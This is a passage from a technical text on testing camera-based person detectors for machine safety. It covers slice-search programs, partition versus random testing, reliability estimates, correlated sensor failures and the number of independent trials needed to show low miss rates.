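Later programs automate more of this work. They look for *slices*, subsets of the test data that share some property, on which a model does badly. Many of the earlier ones group the errors first and try to describe the groups afterwards. The descriptions can be poor: Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, quote "a photo of setup by banana" as an example. Their own program describes the images first:

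1. A version of GPT, OpenAI's language model, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It also compares pairs of images from the data set and names the differences.
2. The model writes a set of values for each attribute, such as standing or lying down for pose, and assigns them to every image.
3. A search program goes through the combinations of values, skips those with fewer than ten images and calculates the average performance on the rest.
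4. It reports combinations that score at least 0.2 below the overall average, and drops any that do better than a shorter combination they contain.

The search is fast because adding a condition never increases the number of matching images. If fewer than ten images show a crouching worker in a fire suit, the program can skip every longer combination that includes both conditions. For combinations of four values, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

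The researchers applied the program to models that estimate people's poses and found from 2,053 failing slices for the largest model to 11,357 for the smallest. Errors were common when people were lying down, wearing black clothes or crossing their legs. In a public set of driving images, the program found between 2,014 and 4,808 slices for four detectors of cars and pedestrians.

These counts are much larger than the number of separate causes. If a program describes each image by 20 attributes, the image belongs to 1,140 different combinations of three, so one badly detected group can produce hundreds of failing slices. Some slices will also fail by chance. Suppose a model gets 85 per cent of images right, whatever they show. It will get six or fewer right in about one in twenty slices of ten images, which is low enough for a slice to be reported. A search through 10,000 such slices would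 then produce about 500 false discoveries.

The discoveries therefore need checking on new data. Chen and colleagues did this indirectly by choosing extra training images from the failing slices and testing the retrained models on images they had set aside. With 500 extra images, one detector's score rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 when the extra images were chosen at random. The slices therefore contained useful information, though this result does not confirm any particular slice.

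The four detectors also had similar weaknesses. On average, the tenths of slices on which they performed worst overlapped by 86 per cent, which agrees with what Wan and Wang found for questions about images. A second camera-based detector is therefore a weak backup for the first.

### Failures the searches miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test images may not contain every type of error, so they also predict other combinations of attribute values on which a detector will fail. One method takes a known failing combination and replaces one value with the most similar value of the same attribute. On combinations predicted this way, a detector's performance was 64.6 per cent lower than its overall performance. The other method asks GPT for difficult combinations, on which the drop was 18 per cent. Both methods use only the attributes and values already on the program's list, so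 they can find an untested interaction, such as crouching in dim light, but not an attribute that the list lacks.

It is hard to tell how much a search for weaknesses has missed unless someone already knows what it should find. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) created a test with known answers in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, using 202,599 celebrity portraits that people had labelled with 40 attributes. A general image classifier identified 94.4 per cent of the portraits as "person", but it misclassified 69 per cent of the women wearing hats. It often answered "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. A person detector may not have this weakness, but anyone building one for a place where many people wear hard hats should test for it.

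The researchers then gave the same errors to three programs that search without a list. They compared each program's top slice with the five worst slices according to the human labels. The number of images in both, divided by the number in either, was between 0.11 and 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. One program, DOMINO, put 64 per cent of the errors into a single slice, which is too broad to suggest a cause. Another, SVM-FD, identified the hat but not the combinations that made it worse. Despite the low overlap, the programs may have found weaknesses that the labels did not cover, but without a clear description, engineers cannot tell what new images to collect.

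Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer to start from a list that safety experts have written. Another network, CLIP, assigns the values to the images, and a search program looks for failing combinations. Because CLIP makes mistakes, the failure rates need correcting. Suppose a detector misses 50 per cent of crouching workers and 3 per cent of everyone else, but only 60 per cent of the images that CLIP labels "crouching" show a crouching worker. The measured miss rate for that label is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.03, or 31 per cent. The researchers recover the true rate with

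$$p(e\mid S)=\frac{p(e\mid C)\,p_{\neg C}-p(e\mid \neg C)\,(1-p_C)}{p_C+p_{\neg C}-1},$$

where $S$ means that the worker is crouching, $C$ that CLIP applies the label, and $e$ that the detector misses the worker. $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ are the shares of positive and negative labels that are correct. If $p_{\neg C}$ is 0.98 in this example, the measured miss rate without the label is 3.9 per cent and the formula returns 50 per cent.

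This holds only if the detector's misses do not depend on CLIP's mistakes, and the researchers found that they sometimes do. Such dependence is plausible in camera images of people, because a worker who is too dark or distant for CLIP to make out the pose is also harder to detect.

They also applied the method to published networks that recognise pedestrians. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak slices. But they cut the people out of the images before labelling them, so the method is unlikely to detect an effect like the one Tuncali and colleagues found, where the car beside a pedestrian affected the result. They searched only for single values and pairs. They state that their program can find weaknesses only along the dimensions on the list, whereas the programs without a list could find new ones.

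Language models can make the list longer. Hüger consulted one because such models have learned about many common failures from public sources. They are therefore useful for recalling factors that others have already described. The Tempe report has been public since 2019, for example, so a model might well suggest a person pushing a bicycle. A factor that nobody has written about is harder to find. HiBug2's comparison of image pairs could help, but only if the factor varies within the data. It could not reveal that trousers matter, for instance, if all the recorded workers wore the same ones.

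A search that skips small groups also misses rare factors. If one labelled person in 10,000 wears trousers with reflective strips, a dataset needs about 100,000 labelled people to include the ten that HiBug2 requires.

### Cases without a name

A search can also fail because no recorded label describes the cause of the misses. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, notes that important failures do not always match the information available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records do not contain. Grouping images by a network's internal representations may not reveal these failures, because training teaches networks to ignore such variation. In a factory, a new camera or stronger image compression might have similar effects.

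Abrecht and colleagues argue that roads are too complex and open for anyone to anticipate every rare case a vehicle may meet, especially cases below the level of things people can describe. A rare case may be an unusual traffic situation or a change in a small patch of the image. The number of possible two-megapixel colour images has more than 14 million digits, so no list could describe them all.

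The size of this number is weak evidence by itself. Most of these images never occur, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a rare case need not be a difficult one. The argument depends on whether unnamed details change the detector's output. There is good evidence that they can, since small changes between video frames can make a detector stop detecting a person, and attackers can design patterns that cause misses. How often this happens by accident in a particular hall has to be measured.

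Abrecht and colleagues also conclude that, since nobody can specify the fine details, developers should record in many different real situations so that these details vary at random. Staging all 25 scenes of a covering test set in one afternoon would keep many of them the same.

### How far a growing list can go

A defender of lists can answer that a list need not be complete at the start, because engineers can add each new discovery as a value and every later detector must then pass tests that include it. Abrecht and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring in the field to find unknown cases and add them to the specification. Adding a value takes little extra testing, as the 63 extra tests for road friction showed. A factory is also less open to unexpected conditions than a street.

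The benefit depends on someone noticing the factor and passing it on. Uber's operators met jaywalkers routinely, but the software changed only after a death. In a factory, most misses will harm nobody and will go unnoticed unless a second system detects them. The motion detector that Kurzidem and colleagues added as a fallback could also do this. Whenever it detects movement and the camera system detects no person, someone can look at the images. A log of these cases would reveal many unlisted factors without an accident.

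The restricted workplace is the strongest part of the answer. A factory manager can remove a condition instead of testing for it, for example by issuing one type of work clothing, covering a window that causes backlight or keeping visitors out while the arm runs. Fixed cameras and machines also reduce the variety of backgrounds, including details nobody can name. A manufacturer loses much of this advantage by selling the same detector to a hundred halls with different floors, lamps and uniforms. Even a single hall changes when the company buys a new machine or new overalls, just as a new treatment changes what X-rays look like.

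Misses without a describable cause are the hardest to cover by extending the list of conditions. Engineers can add the missed image to the training data, but they cannot add a value for it to the list because they do not know which other images it represents. They can still reduce the danger with a sensor that works differently, such as a laser scanner.

Even when engineers can identify every cause, the list may grow too slowly. Suppose the hall has 500 unlisted situations, each of which occurs once in 100,000 encounters and always leads to a miss. Together they cause one miss in 200 encounters. If the engineers find and repair 50 of them a year, the detector still misses one person in 222 after the first year and one in 2,000 after nine years. That final rate is 10,000 times the limit of one in twenty million that we calculated for the robot arm. If a single situation, such as work trousers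 with reflective strips, caused nearly all the misses, finding and repairing it would remove most of the danger.

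## From results per combination to an overall miss rate

Suppose the engineers knew the detector's miss rate in every cell of their list. To work out how often it misses people in the hall, they would also have to know how often each cell occurs and what happens in encounters that fit no cell. The overall miss rate per encounter is

$$m=\sum_i q_i\,m_i+u\,m_u ,$$

where $q_i$ is the share of encounters that fall into cell $i$, $m_i$ is the miss rate in that cell, $u$ is the share of encounters outside the list, and $m_u$ is the miss rate there. The shares $q_i$ and $u$ add up to one. This is Pai's sum over all inputs with the inputs sorted into groups. A coverage score contains none of the four quantities.

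Suppose that 99.9 per cent of encounters fit the list and the detector misses one in 100,000 of them, while it misses one in ten of the remaining 0.1 per cent. Then

$$m=0.999\times 10^{-5}+0.001\times 0.1\approx 1.1\times 10^{-4},$$

or about 1.1 misses in 10,000 encounters. The encounters outside the list account for 91 per cent of the total, so a detector that never missed anyone in a listed cell would be only 9 per cent better. Even then, meeting the limit of one miss in twenty million encounters would require that no more than one encounter in two million falls outside the list. Estimating $u$ takes observation of the hall and is a problem of its own.

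A missing value and a missing attribute affect different parts of the formula. A visitor in a wheelchair fits none of the listed poses, so the encounter counts towards $u$. A worker in grey in front of a grey machine fits the list, because the list has no attribute for the background. That encounter belongs to an ordinary cell and raises its $m_i$. The increase depends on how often workers pass the grey machine, so the miss rate in a cell can differ between two halls even if the list describes both equally well.

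The formula also shows what a list is good for. The figures in this example are invented:

| Situation | Share by day | Share at night | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, upright | 98% | 60% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dim light, upright | 1.9% | 38% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dim light, crouching | 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 20 |

The detector misses about 8 people per 100,000 encounters by day and about 139 on the night shift. If the company introduces night work, engineers who measured only the daytime average have to start again, while those with a rate for each row can quickly recalculate the total, provided that the rates within the rows stay the same.

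### What 25 passes support

The 25 tests that cover every pair of conditions in the factory hall give far less information than this. If they were 25 encounters drawn at random from ordinary use, a detector with miss rate $m$ would pass all of them with probability $(1-m)^{25}$, which falls to 5 per cent at $m=0.113$. So 25 passes would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 11 per cent. This bound is more than two million times the limit for the robot arm.

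The tests are not random draws, so they do not support even this claim. The rule that generated them includes a walking worker in work clothes under the lamps only once, at middle distance and carrying a box. The 25 tests therefore never show this worker unobstructed under the lamps, which may be the most common encounter in the hall. A detector that missed people only in this situation would pass every test. A detector could even pass all 25 tests and miss everyone in the other 935 of the 960 cells.

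The number of tests passed on a covering set cannot confirm that a detector will do as well in ordinary use, even if the set is harder. A tester may expect a detector that finds a kneeling worker in a fire suit to find one walking past in overalls. This is often reasonable, but it is a guess about how the network generalises.

### When one image can stand for a cell

One image is enough to determine a cell's miss rate $m_i$ only if the detector succeeds on every encounter in the cell or fails on every one, so that $m_i$ is either 0 or 1. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls such a class of inputs *homogeneous*. Without homogeneity, one success on a random encounter from the cell rules out only miss rates above 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

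A tester can always claim homogeneity after seeing the results. If one crouching worker is detected and another is missed, the tester can say that the cell was too broad and that a finer division would have separated them. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and paints the target where the arrow lands.

Defining perfectly homogeneous classes in advance does not let testers establish that a detector misses no workers. Suppose they put all the images of workers that the detector finds into one class and all the images of workers it misses into another. Both classes are homogeneous by construction, but testing images from the first class cannot show whether the second is empty. Hamlet and Taylor prove more generally that, with such a division, a program is correct exactly when all the classes of wrong answers are empty. Showing that they are empty requires a proof instead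 of tests.

Engineers who generalise from a data set to a whole operating domain make a similar assumption on a larger scale. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) wrote it as a logical formula in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. Their pedestrian detector sometimes draws boxes that are too small, so they measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover the pedestrian. They then enlarge every box in operation by the largest factors they found, which in their example were 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. To prove that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian, they had to assume that whatever holds for all the training images also holds for all images in operation, which they call an extremely strong condition. The proof also requires that the human labels surround the pedestrians. Enlarging boxes does not help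 when the detector draws no box around a pedestrian.

Conventional protective devices give much better grounds for generalising from one test. A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams across an opening, and it stops the machine when something blocks a beam. If an opaque rod blocks at least one beam wherever the tester holds it, a thicker opaque object, such as an arm or a leg, will too, whatever the person is wearing. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam around the room and measures the light that comes back. Small, dark and distant objects return the least light, so a small dark test object at the edge of the range can represent nearly every larger, brighter or closer one. Engineers can identify the exceptions, such as polished surfaces that reflect the beam away from the scanner, from the physics of the device.

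These tests work because making the object larger or less dark does not make it harder to detect, so the worst case lies at a known extreme. Learned detectors don't reliably behave this way. Adding reflective strips can make a car respond worse to a person, as in Kidd and Spivey's tests, and a mild change can do more harm than a strong one, as in Wan and Wang's. A network may behave in an orderly way along one attribute, such as distance, and engineers can check this by moving a volunteer through the hall in small steps. But nobody knows how to construct the person who is hardest for a given network to detect, so no worst-case mannequin can represent everyone else.

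### Dividing the inputs or drawing them at random

Software researchers began to compare the two approaches decades ago. In *partition testing*, the tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries some from each, while in *random testing* the tester draws from all inputs without regard to class. Using the notation from above, $n$ random tests reveal at least one failure with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. With $n_i$ tests in class $i$, the probability is

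$$1-\prod_i (1-m_i)^{n_i}.$$

If a detector always fails in one of 25 equally common classes and never in the others, one test in each class is certain to reveal the failure, while 25 random tests have a 64 per cent chance. Hamlet and Taylor show that with equally common classes and one test in each, the same number of random tests is always at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, as likely to find a failure. So dividing the inputs gives close to its largest possible advantage in this example. When failures are rare, the two methods are almost equally good unless there are very many classes.

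Hamlet and Taylor then varied an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos, in which the classes occur with different frequencies and a few of them nearly always fail. Random testing was at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing in every variation. In the original case, 32 random tests were as good as 25 tests spread over the classes. Hamlet and Taylor were surprised that making the classes more homogeneous helped very little. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) also describes the early studies as showing no significant advantage for partition testing.

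Partition testing did better when the failures lay in classes that ordinary use seldom reaches. In one of Hamlet and Taylor's simulations with low overall failure rates, it was clearly better if each rare class had at least a 1 per cent chance of failing completely. At 0.1 per cent, random testing was significantly better, because most tests of rare classes were wasted. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that partition testing's advantage comes only from testing more in regions where failures can occur. This fits Wan and Wang's finding that records of past failures are a better guide than the list alone.

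There is one way of dividing the inputs that never does worse than random testing, which is to give each class tests in proportion to its frequency, so that $n_i=nq_i$. The inequality between geometric and arithmetic means then gives

$$\prod_i(1-m_i)^{nq_i}\le\Big(\sum_i q_i(1-m_i)\Big)^{n}=(1-m)^n ,$$

so the chance that all failures stay hidden is never greater than with $n$ random tests. But a covering test set departs from these proportions on purpose, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

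Because of the same departure, estimating a rate from such tests takes a great many of them. Suppose a team goes far beyond pairwise coverage and runs 25 random tests in each of the 960 cells, 24,000 in total, and the detector passes them all. Suppose also that 60 per cent of all encounters fall into a single cell. At 95 per cent confidence, the results are compatible with a miss rate of 11.3 per cent in that cell, and therefore 6.8 per cent overall. If the team had instead drawn 24,000 encounters at random and the detector had passed them all, the team could claim fewer than one miss in about 8,000. Moving most of the tests to the common cell would recover much of the difference, but the team would know less about the other cells.

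### Repairing a detector and measuring it

Engineers can repair the failures that testing finds, so *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how often a program still fails after the repairs. The methods are *debug testing*, in which testers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, and *operational testing*, in which they sample inputs in proportion to how often those inputs occur in use.

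In the simplest version of the model, a single group of failing inputs makes up a share $q$ of ordinary use, and each debug test hits this group with probability $d$. If one hit is enough to find and repair the fault, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is $q(1-d)^T$ with debug testing and $q(1-q)^T$ with operational testing. Debug testing is therefore better when $d>q$, meaning that the testers' suspicions lead them to failing inputs more often than ordinary use would. If debug tests cost more, and the same budget covers either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_R$ operational tests, then for small $q$ and $d$ debug testing is better when $dT_D>qT_R$.

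We expected to meet a crouching worker in a fire suit once in 50,000 encounters. If the detector always misses such workers, 25 ordinary encounters have about a one in 2,000 chance of revealing this, while the covering set is certain to include one.

The result changes if the detector has another blind spot that the list does not describe. Suppose it also misses workers in front of the grey machine, who make up one encounter in 2,000, and the grey machine is in none of the 25 test pictures. The detector then misses 5.2 people in 10,000 encounters, and it still misses 5.0 after the covering set has exposed the problem with fire suits and the engineers have repaired it. A trial of 5,000 ordinary encounters would probably not reveal the problem with fire suits, but it would have a 92 per cent chance of revealing the one with the grey machine, which causes 25 times as many misses. Frankl and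 colleagues likewise found that the method that is best at finding failures need not leave the most reliable program, because it may find failures that hardly ever occur in use. They also cite Weyuker and Jeng, who observed that the comparison depends on how strongly the classes concentrate the failing inputs.

Frankl and colleagues conclude that operational testing of a very reliable program will hardly ever encounter a failure, so deliberately searching for failures is the only realistic way to improve the program further. They also conclude that this search cannot show that the program has become reliable enough, because the failure rate on tests not drawn from ordinary use has no necessary relation to the failure rate in use.

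Adding difficult images to a test set can lower the measured performance of an unchanged network. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, extend a test set to fill gaps in its coverage and to include other difficult images. They expect measured performance to fall at first if the new images are well chosen, and they regard the fall as a sign of success. Performance fell in both of their examples, a network that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. The failure rate on such a set depends on the testers' skill at finding difficult images as well as on the quality of the network.

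Retraining a detector to fix a failure may invalidate the miss rates already measured for each cell. Frankl and colleagues assume that a repair removes one group of failures and introduces no new ones, which they admit is a simplification even for ordinary programs. The assumption is more doubtful for a neural network, because retraining changes weights that affect every image. A detector retrained to find workers in fire suits may therefore get worse at something else. Hamlet and Taylor also point out that once engineers have corrected the faults a set of tests exposed, passing those tests has little further significance. This applies to a detector retrained until it passes all 25 tests, because it has been fitted to them.

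### Adding up very small cells

Some researchers have tried to calculate an overall failure rate for a neural network from cells that are far smaller than "crouching worker in a fire suit". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use cells so small that every image in a cell should have the same correct label. Their method has four steps:

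1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, and divide the space of possible inputs into cells narrower than that.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall into each cell, by smoothing the collected examples into a continuous distribution.
3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how often the network is wrong.
4. Multiply the frequency of each cell by its failure rate, add up the products, and calculate a confidence limit from the uncertainty of both estimates.

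They first tried this on points in a square, which a network had to sort into two classes. With 62,500 cells the estimated failure rate was 0.49 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent on ordinary test data. (The published upper limit of 0.4899 per cent fits their formula only if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations.)

The method relies on several strong assumptions. The data must reflect the frequencies in actual use, although developers usually balance the classes in training data deliberately. Inputs must be uniformly distributed within each cell, and the errors in all the estimates must be independent. The most worrying assumption for a safety case is that the network does better than guessing in every cell. The method uses this assumption to justify treating the network's majority answer as correct in cells that contain no labelled example. If the network is consistently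 wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts the cell as free of failures, so the estimate could leave out a detector's complete blind spots. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having people label such regions, but that requires a way of finding them.

On real images the number of cells is a serious obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress the images to 8 or 16 numbers with a second neural network, divide up this smaller space, and assess only the most frequent cells. They tested the method on two standard collections of small pictures, handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10):

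| Collection | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The estimates are higher because the method also tests many slightly altered versions of each picture, and the networks often get these wrong. Whether 23.4 per cent is closer to the truth than 8.5 depends on whether a real camera produces such alterations as often as the method assumes. The experiments do not establish this, and the estimates for images have no confidence limits.

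Zhao and colleagues offer two options for cells that nobody has assessed. The first is to assume that the network fails there as often as in the assessed cells, which means assuming that the untested cells are no harder. The second, more cautious option is to assume that it always fails there, which means setting $m_u=1$ in the formula at the start of this section. If the assessed cells make up 99 per cent of use, the calculated failure rate then cannot be lower than 1 per cent, however good the network is. To get below one in twenty million, the assessed cells would have to make up more than 99.999995 per cent of use.

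Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method by drawing a random sample of the small regions around known images and weighting the results by frequency. This let them calculate a confidence limit for images too, by also assuming that most of the uncertainty comes from the sampling. They applied the method to the object detector YOLOv3 on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas canisters, and on a small ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic signs.

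They also compared ordinary training with *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on images altered to mislead it. This lowered the estimated failure rate for the underwater vehicle. But for the ground robot, the detector's mean average precision score on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to 0.81, and the results suggest that the training may have made it less reliable overall. Resistance to small changes does not make up for mistakes on ordinary images, so a reliability estimate has to include both kinds of failure.

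These experiments used a detector, but the reliability model covers only whether it classifies an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave object location, detection timing and tracking to future work. Their model would count a worker labelled as a cart as a failure, but cases where the detector draws no box around a worker until it is too late would need a separate measure.

The part of the method that estimates how often situations occur carries over to the factory hall fairly easily. It requires recorded images but no labels for the correct answers, so a year of footage could supply frequencies for many of the more common combinations.

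### Sensors that fail in the same cell

Companies can also calculate a low failure rate by combining several sensors. BMW did this for a system that drives a car in motorway traffic jams. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the approach with a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. To allow for the small sample, the researchers estimate the miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this rate by testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops.

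The calculation assumes that sensors fail independently, and summing over cells shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose each of three sensors misses two pedestrians in 1,000. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors fail together about 1.2 times in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose all the misses happen in dense fog, which accounts for one encounter in 100. Each sensor then misses one pedestrian in five in fog and none elsewhere. Even if the sensors fail independently in fog, at least two of them miss 10.4 per cent of pedestrians there. Over all encounters, the system fails about once in 1,000, or 87 times as often as in the first calculation.

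Werling and colleagues treat independence between the sensors as an assumption for a first analysis and examine dependence in a separate step. In the factory hall, Kurzidem and colleagues added a motion detector as a fallback for the camera detector. Multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates is safe only if they do not share difficult conditions. Testing both on the same staged scenes would show where they fail together.

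## Measuring the miss rate with random trials

Engineers can estimate how often a detector misses people in a hall by counting the misses in a random sample of real encounters, without dividing the encounters into cells. Medical researchers measure the effect of a drug in much the same way. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that trust in a learned system should rest primarily on such a test. Training a large network is an almost chaotic process, they write, so a network can handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. They also criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding extensive documentation but no testable level of quality.

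They ask developers for three things:

1. **A definition of the application from which testers can draw random samples.** No formula can describe every possible encounter, so the definition describes a procedure. In the hall with the robot arm, testers might pick random times over a whole year and take the next person who comes within three metres of the moving arm. Informed outsiders must be able to understand the definition in the same way as the developers.
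2. **A minimum performance that follows from the risk analysis.** For the arm, this would be a maximum miss rate per encounter.
3. **A test on independent random samples from the defined application.** No information about these samples may reach the training process, even through what the engineers remember. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject fixed test sets for certification, because some knowledge of them could always find its way into training.

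### What a random sample contains without a list

Suppose one encounter in 200 involves a worker in trousers with reflective strips, a condition nobody thought to list. A random sample of 2,000 encounters will still contain about ten such workers. If the detector misses them, those misses count toward the overall miss rate in proportion to how often they would occur in use, as they should.

Rarer conditions may not appear in the trials at all. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 30,000. When the detector misses someone, the cause may be unclear, so the engineers will have a better idea of the miss rate than of what to repair.

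To count the misses, testers need a second record of who came near the arm, such as a log from the motion detector at Fraunhofer. The estimate leaves out anyone absent from both records.

### Three divided by the miss rate

As in the calculation for the 25 passes, a detector with miss rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is no higher than $p$ set this to 5 per cent and solve for $n$:

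$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses at most one person in 10,000, testers need 29,956 encounters without a miss, or about 30,000. A detector that misses exactly one person in 10,000 would pass this trial one time in twenty. The number of encounters needed is about 3 divided by the miss rate, and for 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.61. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) accordingly gives 4.61 million successful tests for a claim of one failure in a million.

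For a failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, which falls to about 5% at $T\approx 3/\lambda$. Showing that the rate is no higher than one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper edge of level d, therefore takes about 3 million hours without a failure. A single machine running day and night would need about 340 years.

Even one miss weakens the result considerably. The limits in the table are again for 95 per cent confidence.

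| Misses observed | Highest plausible miss rate after 30,000 encounters | Encounters needed to show one miss in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6,300 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,800 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,900 | 77,500 |

The testers must decide in advance how many misses they will allow. If they start with 30,000 encounters and extend the trial whenever the detector misses someone, a poor detector gets several chances to pass.

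Good detectors can also fail the trial. A detector that misses one person in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a detector needs a miss rate about 28 times lower than the permitted rate.

### From an hourly target to encounters

For the robot arm with 20 encounters an hour, we converted the limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours into one miss in 20 million encounters. The same division for quieter halls gives:

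| Encounters an hour | Permitted miss rate | Encounters needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 20 | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |

In ordinary operation, each row takes the same 3 million hours, because a quiet hall has a looser requirement per encounter but fewer encounters. Only more frequent encounters or more machines would shorten the trial. A manufacturer with 100 identical arms, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years. The arm at Fraunhofer, whose risk assessment led to level b, would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous running.

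The numbers are far larger for road vehicles. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) start from German traffic deaths in 2019 and assume that an average human driver causes a death at most once in 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, camera perception is allowed to cause at most one twentieth as many deaths, and testers need to label only one image for every ten metres driven. Direct proof would then take 1.5 trillion images without a fatal error. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Under their least favourable assumptions, the proof would take 23,000 trillion images.

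Safety engineers encountered this obstacle long before they used learned detectors. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They argued that models that extrapolate from the improvement during debugging still require excessive testing. In the same year Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a program is that it has run for $t$ hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing.

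A moderate reliability target can be feasible to test for ordinary software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* conjectures that many embedded programs are small enough to run through millions of tests easily. A computer can generate the inputs for such a program and run it at full speed. Testing a person detector requires people to walk up to a machine as they would at work, so a trial is realistic for a target such as one miss in 10,000 but not for one in 20 million.

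### Images, people and independent trials

The formulas apply to independent trials, and successive images of one person are not independent. At 25 images a second, a worker who stands beside the arm for 20 minutes supplies 30,000 images but only one trial.

Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured how much this matters. They ran a version of the detector YOLOv8 on public videos of pedestrians filmed from above and placed simulated robots on a grid in the scene. Each robot had to stop whenever a pedestrian was less than half a metre away. In one scene, even with the most accurate method they used to locate people, the robots failed to stop in 2,824 of 4,981 dangerous samples (56.7 per cent).

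Independent samples would give a 95 per cent interval for this rate of about 55.3 to 58.1 per cent. Taiwo and Ekechi instead divided the video into ten-second blocks and repeatedly drew whole blocks at random, so that images close together in time stayed together. Their interval runs from 51.5 to 61.1 per cent. About 400 independent samples, one twelfth of the number they had, would give an interval this wide.

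They also counted events, meaning unbroken stretches during which one pedestrian was too close to one robot. In 806 of the 1,778 events, or 45 per cent, the robot never stopped. Even these events are far from independent, because only 78 pedestrians produced them, an average of 23 each.

This recent study by Taiwo and Ekechi is a sound example of how to report a miss rate, but the rate is very high, at 56.7%. The software had no position for the pedestrian in 33.0 percentage points of that, and a wrong position in the rest. Taiwo and Ekechi used a detector that had not been retrained for views from above, and they note that such training would change the results. Their intervals are only approximate because each scene yields few blocks.

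For a machine, the natural trial is the whole encounter, until it has stopped or can no longer stop in time. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's tracking software loses track of a stopped vehicle ahead after nine consecutive missed images, and five more make a crash unavoidable. A run of 14 misses in that example is one dangerous failure, although a single missed image is harmless.

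Encounters can depend on one another too. If 30,000 encounters involve the same 40 workers, and the detector always misses people of a certain build or in a certain jacket, there are only 40 chances to discover this. Even if the detector misses none of them, the share of such people in the wider population could still be as high as 7 per cent. This matters little if only those 40 workers will ever approach the arm, but a great deal if the company hires temporary staff or sells the system to other factories.

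Trials are also not independent when engineers tune a detector on the images they use to judge it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, published in 2025, proposes choosing the confidence threshold that misses the fewest pedestrians in the foreground of a validation set. If that threshold misses none, the researchers conclude, correct detection of every such pedestrian is ensured. This is true of the validation set itself. For future pedestrians, 1,000 independent successes would support a miss rate of at most 3 in 1,000, and those successes would have to come from new images, because the engineers chose the threshold for its success on the old ones.

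### When the count starts again

A trial's result applies only to the trained network that was tested. Nessler and colleagues distinguish *locked* systems, which stay unchanged after the test, from systems that receive regular updates. Any update can make performance better or worse, and they see a new valid test as the only way to measure its true effect. Suppose a hall has 20 encounters an hour around the clock and the supplier updates the detector every month. Each version then has about 14,400 encounters, so even with no misses, data from the hall can never support a claim better than one miss in 4,800.

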